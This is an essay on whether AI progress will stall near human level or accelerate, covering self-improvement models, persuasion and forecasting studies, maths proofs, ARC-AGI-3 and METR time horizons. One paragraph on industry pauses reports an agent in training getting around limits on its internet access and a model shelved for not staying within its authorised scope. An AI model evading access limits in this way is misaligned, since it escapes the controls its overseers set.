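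Naam's evidence is about what AI does without help. At OpenAI, models completed 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80 per cent of those that would take roughly 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, a model from early 2026 succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person three hours. Naam also points out that Anthropic's chart of Claude's role in research shows no tasks that Claude completed autonomously. METR's later report supports this point. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

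These figures show that fully automated AI research had not arrived by the autumn of 2026. They are less relevant to the claim at issue, because the loop would start from AGI, which by most definitions would need much less help than these models do. Naam also wrote in September that progress had not accelerated, but METR's evidence has since cast doubt on that.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reviews the dispute. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas calculate that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where within a few years models went from adding unreliably to solving famous open problems, mainly through persistence and a large supply of easy discoveries. The comparison is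 imperfect because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing a new training method may require an expensive run.

It may be hard to tell who is right before the outcome is obvious. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model to show that AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. In the model, companies that share improvements can form a self-amplifying system together even if none would alone, so an evaluation of Anthropic by itself could miss it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no expert consensus on whether progress would accelerate or plateau. It warned that new data might not settle the question because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works.

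### Better at AI research, but at what else?

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead straight to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from broad abilities useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become vastly better at programming, mathematics and making training efficient, while its legal judgement or management skill improved slowly for lack of suitable data.

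Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, objects to the common assumption that general superintelligence will arrive shortly after AI research is automated. He thinks AI would still need practice in the real world, which research inside a computer doesn't provide. Cunningham and colleagues agree that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but note that a narrow system might discover something that would help with almost everything, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples while they work.

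The loop might also run out of easy improvements. Suppose training has two steps that each take half of the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminates all the computing that step needs, total efficiency only doubles. The burst of progress then ends unless AI can improve the other step too. Some steps also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

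Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's research agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants have cut the training time by a factor of 33 through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve on the contest's 78th record, set in March 2026, and they made only small contributions. A program that people have already optimised so heavily is a hard test, but frontier AI research may be similar, since thousands of well-paid people have been working on it for years.

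METR (2026), written by two of the economics paper's authors, considers none of these reasons for a fizzle overwhelming and can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. METR also examined Anthropic and found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

### Cost and deliberate slowdown

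AI could also stall near the human level because going further is too expensive. To keep up the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip spending, a company that spent $20 billion this year would have to spend almost $2 trillion in five years. Unless AI brings in enough revenue to cover this, spending has to slow, which would end most of the growth in computing power. Local opposition adds to the difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

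A spending limit would slow progress rather than stop it. At the growth rates given earlier, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year, though algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers had fewer new computers for experiments. There is also no particular reason that spending would reach its limit just as AI reached human level. If AGI turned out to be very profitable, investors would have a reason to spend more once it arrived.

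People could also choose to stop, which Chalmers allowed for with his condition that nothing intervenes. In 2026 some companies briefly paused part of their work. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

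In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Huang and US President Donald Trump disagreed. METR found that Anthropic was improving at twice the old rate during these months, so the pauses had not produced a plateau there.

A plateau of many years would need much more than this. Every company able to build superintelligence, in China as well as the United States, would have to hold back, and each would give up a larger advantage the closer it got. Governments might agree to enforce this if the danger were clear enough. The forecast of AGI without superintelligence would then come true for political reasons, but only for as long as the agreement held.

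### Forecasts of dates

Many forecasts quoted on this subject are about when some kind of AI will arrive, not directly about what follows. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on the pace of AI development. According to Exame, the paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

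Forecasters outside the companies tend to expect later dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. But the panel's definition required AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a standard far above the level of the median person.

In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a general system that would also have to pass harder tests, including assembling a model car. Using the weaker definition of AGI instead of the stronger one would therefore lengthen the gap between AGI and superintelligence by about four years, though neither forecast covers when superintelligence would arrive.

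### Forecasts of the gap

In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked them to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate how soon machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years.

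That is probably the best survey evidence for a long gap, but the question covered a shorter interval than the one from AGI to superintelligence. The interval began when machines already beat people at everything, long after they would match the median person. It ended when machines were vastly better than people, and being vastly cheaper counted as vastly better, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence. On the other hand, the respondents answered before coding agents existed, and many researchers have since underestimated the speed of progress.

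In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked respondents about the argument that a feedback loop from automated research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. About 30 per cent thought the argument was more likely than not to be broadly right, and nearly half thought it was unlikely to be.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, is at the other extreme. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives less than a year after AI that programs better than the best human engineers, which might not yet be AGI. The scenario assumes that each stage of automation multiplies the pace of research, first by single digits and eventually by hundreds or more. Davidson and Houlden, whose range for r appears above, were more cautious, giving about a 60 per cent chance that full automation of AI research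 would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led on behalf of some 30 countries, gives no estimate of the gap. It treats a plateau, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible up to 2030. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the report considers AI-assisted research a possible cause of faster progress but stresses that the size of the effect is uncertain. Since r could be anywhere from well below 1 to above 2, that caution is reasonable, and a gap of a decade or more remains possible. But a long gap would require research to become hard quickly, or computing power, money or politics to limit progress. Nothing measured at Anthropic by November 2026 showed that happening.

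## Where has AI already exceeded people, and where does it fall short?

If something limited AI to the human level, progress in each skill should slow as AI approached the best people at it. A fair test uses skills that a sceptic named in advance, so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the results.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that few mental tasks resemble chess, where human limitations are so severe that a computer can far outperform every player. They thought many other tasks are hard because chance affects the outcome, and that trained people may already be close to the best possible performance. In a passage quoted in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they predicted that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", adding in brackets "particularly teams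 of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, said these predictions had already been falsified or soon would be. Results since then count against Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, but neither prediction has been tested exactly.

### Persuasion

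Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with people in four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted about something non-political.

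| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who returned for coaching spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have said in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9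 for AI.

AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This restricted version made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. Outside an experiment, nobody has to restrict AI's writing this way, but a spoken debate might remove much of its advantage.

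The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

These results don't directly test the prediction. Changing one's mind about a policy is not an action, and it need not go against one's interests. Giving away a bonus is an action against one's self-interest, but a mild one when it means a few pence for a children's charity. The human persuaders also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had singled out teams with tools. Ethics approval for a direct test would be hard to get, since the researchers would have to try to talk people into harming themselves. The results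 therefore don't refute the prediction as worded, but the reason behind it looks much weaker, because people with years of training were evidently not close to the limit of persuasion.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Neither AI nor humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

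### Forecasting

Professional forecasters were still ahead of AI in February 2026, according to Metaculus (2026), which projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched superforecasters, the people with the best records, on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions. On September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth.

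In the leading systems, language models from several companies research parts of a question and then debate the answer. Their main advantage is again how much work they can do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes an agent that read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents for a single question. He estimates that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. A year earlier, he had written that AI could not compete with the best people.

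Even so, he compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. A season has a limited number of questions, so luck matters. The scoring also rewards entrants who answer many questions and keep updating their answers, which is easy for a program but tedious for a person with a job. Trading profits are even weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but when many people trade, some will win spectacularly by chance.

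The Cup is an imperfect test of the prediction for three reasons. Its questions went beyond geopolitics, for example to whether an American state would restrict data centres. AI beat individuals rather than teams with tools. And the July result showed parity, not that AI meaningfully outperformed anyone. A better test would compare a team of superforecasters with AI on several dozen elections. It would still need a rule about which tools the team may use, because good forecasters already use AI for research.

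AI is weaker on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. These questions matter more than ordinary ones to anyone choosing a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to catch up gradually.

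### Mathematics

AI went from failing the hardest mathematics tests to passing them in about a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. It launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent. Epoch later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent in September 2026, solving 42 of the 43. According to QbitAI, Astra then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

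These problems had known answers. In the same month, OpenAI claimed a result that nobody had, about the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity, and f any outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth, and it poses the problem in four versions. Two state that the flow stays smooth forever when there is no outside force. The other two state that the flow breaks down for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force.

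OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the proof covers the last two versions of the problem. In the proof, a smooth force stirs a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex shrinks and spins ever faster until the solution breaks down after a finite time. Without a force, the fluid would stay at rest, so the proof does not show that a solution can break down without one.

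An unreleased model did the work, with up to 10,000 agents running at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. OpenAI had given it all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to only this one.

The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. The model may have had some human help. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's software. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen their unpublished work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had improved its models.

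On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have proved a breakdown with no outside force. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard this version as the real problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge also used AI throughout, but their 79-page paper depends on a numerical calculation they had not yet released, so nobody outside the team could check it.

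The same day, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with an internal version of Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. Outsiders have checked this result far more thoroughly. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. Within a day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*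 (2026) reports. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay. It normally requires publication, at least a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

On October 6, OpenAI had also released 722 manuscripts written by the model behind its Navier-Stokes proof. They include a result on where the Riemann zeta function cannot be zero and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Many come with Lean proofs that anyone can check by computer. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors.

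AI has proved at least one theorem that generations of mathematicians could not, though sometimes with human help. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler problem he already understood. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he does not yet fully understand its part of the argument. Neither company's model has matched good mathematicians at explaining why a result is true, which is a large part of what mathematicians want from a proof.

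### One model, two scores on new puzzles

AI can learn mathematics from a huge written record. ARC-AGI-3, from Chollet's series of tests, is meant to remove that advantage by using small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what each control does, what counts as winning and how to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes the levels and how many actions it needs compared with people.

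ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for the same model, and the difference comes from the scaffold. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down, so the model loses the rest of the reasoning behind its earlier moves. The other scaffold uses features OpenAI built for its models to keep the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the record when it gets too long. On that scaffold, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard one.

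Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold to compare models on equal terms. The 99.9 per cent score is a better guide to what a customer can get from the system, and it is arguably a fairer comparison with people, who remember their plans between moves. But it should not be compared with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this comparison circulated widely and that the site's own launch coverage had made it. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, still an enormous increase for one summer. The best score in March had been about half a per cent.

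ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of human play that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent. OpenAI had a reason to want a low estimate, and the estimate covers the public games, not the private ones used for Astra's scores. ARC Prize's own comparison also suggests that typical human play is weaker than the 100 per cent figure implies. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. That median excludes everyone who failed the level.

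ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in this kind of efficiency, so this is another area where AI has done better than informed people expected. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Counting actions within a game also leaves out Astra's vast prior training.

### Memory and lasting lessons

The two scores bear on a weakness that both Karpathy and Hassabis had named. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at these games. The standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced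 a sixth as much text. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn was therefore due to a fault in the surrounding software.

However, a model has to select what to keep in a summary before it is clear what will matter, so a detail that seems irrelevant on the first day of a project may be gone when it is needed on the tenth. The AGI score from Hendrycks and colleagues gives some idea of progress up to 2025. For working memory, the information a system can hold during a task, GPT-4 got 2 points out of 10 and GPT-5 got 4.

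GPT-5 made no such progress at storing long-term memories, scoring zero as GPT-4 had. People call the missing ability continual learning, which means learning from experience and retaining the lessons. Forecasting companies have found a use for this forgetfulness. Because their systems have no memory of what happened next, the companies can give them old data and repeatedly test which instructions would have produced the best forecast.

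AI's limited ability to learn on the job is a handicap for most work. The notes a scaffold saves work well for facts, such as which format a client prefers, but less well for skills, which are hard to write down. A file of notes that grows for a year will also eventually hold more than the model can use at once. The alternative is to keep adjusting the model's weights while it works, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it already knew, and a customer could teach it something false or dangerous. Developers update models with fresh data every few months, which is a slow and centralised form of learning. No good measurement exists of how quickly the gap is closing. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 don't provide one, because a player only has to remember things until the game ends.

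### Easy mistakes beside expert answers

AI models can excel at difficult mathematics and still read clocks less accurately than people. In September 2025, a test called ClockBench asked models to tell the time from pictures of clock faces. People got about 89 per cent right and the best model about 13 per cent. By the following spring, the best model got about 50 per cent right, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which contrasts this result with an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

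AI has progressed quickly, and earlier failures have been fixed. Telling the Future reports that models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry" and give probabilities that did not add up to 100 per cent. Today's forecasting agents still fail to read some ordinary web pages, sometimes misapply probability and sometimes miss connections that a person would make.

Basic errors as a whole may not be disappearing at the same rate. Researchers publish a test such as ClockBench because models do badly at it, which gives developers a reason to fix that particular fault. Other faults remain unknown until somebody runs into them. To find out how common such errors are, researchers would have to draw easy tasks at random from ordinary life and repeat the test with each new model.

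### LeCun's argument from robots

Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence and often points to robots to explain why. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table without any training. AI can pass professional exams, but no household robot can do what the ten-year-old does. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and that machines will have to learn it by watching and predicting what happens.

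To support this, he calculates that a four-year-old has seen at least as much data as a large language model is trained on. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. A large language model trains on perhaps 20 trillion word fragments of about three bytes each, or 6 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

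The calculation shows that text is not the only rich source of data, but bytes are a crude measure of learning. Most of the data the eye sends to the brain is repetitive, and children born blind grow up with normal intelligence on a small fraction of what sighted children receive. Robots also fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as clumsy hands and short battery life. Developers can train models on video or robot data, and many already do.

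Driving used to be LeCun's best example, but it now supports only half of his case. Waymo's driverless taxis have covered more than 100 million miles, and the company reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. But a teenager still learns to drive much faster, since the taxis needed years of development, detailed maps and several kinds of sensor.

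AI is further behind at household work. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford researchers ran in 2025, programs controlled a simulated robot doing 50 household chores. The winner completed about 12 per cent of its attempts, and scored about 26 per cent with credit for partly finished chores. The simulated robot had no broken motors or flat batteries, so hardware can't explain the failures. The result is about a year old, and the next competition's may be different.

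In July 2025, METR estimated how fast AI was improving in several fields, measured by the length of task it could handle. In software, mathematics and science questions, that length was doubling every two to six months. For Tesla's self-driving software, it was doubling about every 20 months. If those rates held for three years, task length would grow at least 64-fold in the first group and about 3.5-fold in self-driving. AI would keep catching up with people at physical tasks, but for some years it would remain poor at housework while pulling further ahead at desk work. The slower physical progress would delay AGI under Hassabis's definition, which includes physical skill, but not under a definition limited to cognitive tasks.

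## What makes a task hard for an agent, and how is difficulty measured?

Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Suppose one accountant spends a day checking 500 receipts against a bank statement, and another spends the same day finding out why a company's accounts don't balance. A mistake on one receipt doesn't affect the other 499. But the second accountant uses each finding to decide where to look next, so a wrong conclusion in the morning can waste the afternoon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the same distinction. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

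The number of steps that depend on earlier ones is a separate measure of difficulty from how long the task takes a human. Vague goals also make a task harder. Two programmers will agree on whether a program sorts a list correctly, but may disagree on whether a website looks trustworthy. How often competent people disagree about the result roughly measures how vague the goal was. A task is also harder to delegate if checking the result takes almost as long as doing the work.

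A mistake in a short task can lose as much money, or take as long to undo, as one in a long task. Cancelling the wrong flight, for example, is quick to do but can be expensive to reverse. An agent could do well on day-long programming projects and still be a poor choice for a quick job that nobody can undo.

### How errors add up

If a task has n steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent reliability per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it completes the same task about 90 per cent of the time. The number of steps at which success falls to one half is

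n = ln 0.5 / ln p

which gives 69 steps at 99 per cent and 138 at 99.5 per cent. An improvement of half a percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can do.

This calculation treats every error as final, but many can be corrected. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the share of steps that leave a lasting error falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent. Its success rate on 100 steps then rises from 37 to 90 per cent, even though it makes just as many errors at first. Starting again can also help, provided somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. An agent that succeeds 37 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts about 90 per cent of the time, if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons.

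A task is easier for an agent when the work is easy to check. If a program crashes, the agent gets an error message and can respond to it. But an agent that guesses wrong about what a client wanted may build on that guess for hours, because nothing alerts it to the mistake.

Agents have become better at recovering from actions that don't work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of its failures, the GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, its most common fault. The comparison is rough because o1 solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

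Errors can also make further errors more likely, which the simple calculation leaves out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model had a list of words with a number for each. In every round, it received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Even models that were almost perfect in a single round lost accuracy as the rounds went on.

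To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier rounds. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, perhaps because models trained to continue text tend to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer did not. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The experiment shows that a model can fail at a long task even when it has the right method and can do each step. It doesn't show how far agents get with ordinary work, because a real agent would write a short program to add the numbers.

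### How METR measures length

Steps are hard to count in real work because people divide the same task into different numbers of them. METR instead measures how long a task takes a person. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, the agent has to pick out the shell script from four file names. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

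The researchers then paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and timed them. They collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. For 21 tasks, nobody had set a usable time, so they estimated the length.

Each AI agent attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored the results. Some tasks have a continuous score, such as how much faster a program became, and for these the researchers set a pass mark at human performance. They then fitted a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

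P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. Because of the logarithm, doubling a task's length from one hour to two has the same effect as doubling it from ten to twenty.

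The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's tracker shows that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on each task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only one task in 64.

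That helps users who can learn which tasks an agent handles, since they can give it those and do the rest themselves. It also means retrying often won't help, because on many tasks the agent fails for the same reason each time.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of human-equivalent work. Its successes then decay like a radioactive element, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

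S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

with the 50 per cent horizon h as the half-life. This is the same compounding as before, with minutes in place of steps. The model needs only one number per agent, so anyone who knows the 50 per cent horizon can calculate the others. The 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times as long, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth as long.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, fits Ord's model badly. Its 50 per cent horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 289 minutes. Under Ord's model, its 80 per cent horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The table compares Ord's model with the curve that passes through both of METR's figures.

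| Length of task | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 28% |

On METR's curve, Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks and much more reliable on long ones than a constant failure rate implies. This may be because an agent is most likely to fail early in a task, when it has to understand the problem and choose an approach. Later mistakes may be easier to repair.

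Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that the rate falls as a task goes on. It also cites fits by Hamilton, who used a more flexible formula,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale. When κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when κ is below 1, it falls over time. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Opus 4.5's two horizons would require a κ of about 0.48.

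But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that this reading doesn't follow from METR's curves, because differences between tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It would succeed at 47 per cent of one-hour tasks and 44 per cent of two-hour tasks. Its failure rate would be constant within each task, but would seem to drop sharply after the first hour because the agent would already have failed at nearly all the tasks in the harder half.

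GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that differences of this kind are large. A single curve across many tasks cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but repeated runs of the same task can.

Part of the gap may also come from METR's choice of curve, as Thomas Kwa explained in a list of the method's limits for METR (January 2026). The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR doesn't measure the 80 per cent horizon separately. If a new model starts to solve some very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the 80 per cent horizon can fall even if the model does no worse on short tasks. The 27 minutes are therefore weaker evidence of unreliability than they appear.

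Some work requires far more than 80 per cent reliability. Kwa mentions tasks worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Opus 4.5 would have been that reliable on tasks of up to about eight minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only up to about 20 seconds under the curve in the table. Neither figure is a measurement, and Kwa thinks measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take around 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost all free of faults. So METR's data can show that agents often succeed at substantial work, but not which tasks they can safely do unchecked.

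### From four minutes to a working week

The 50 per cent horizon has grown very quickly. The table's figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's, and most use the rounding in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
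| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

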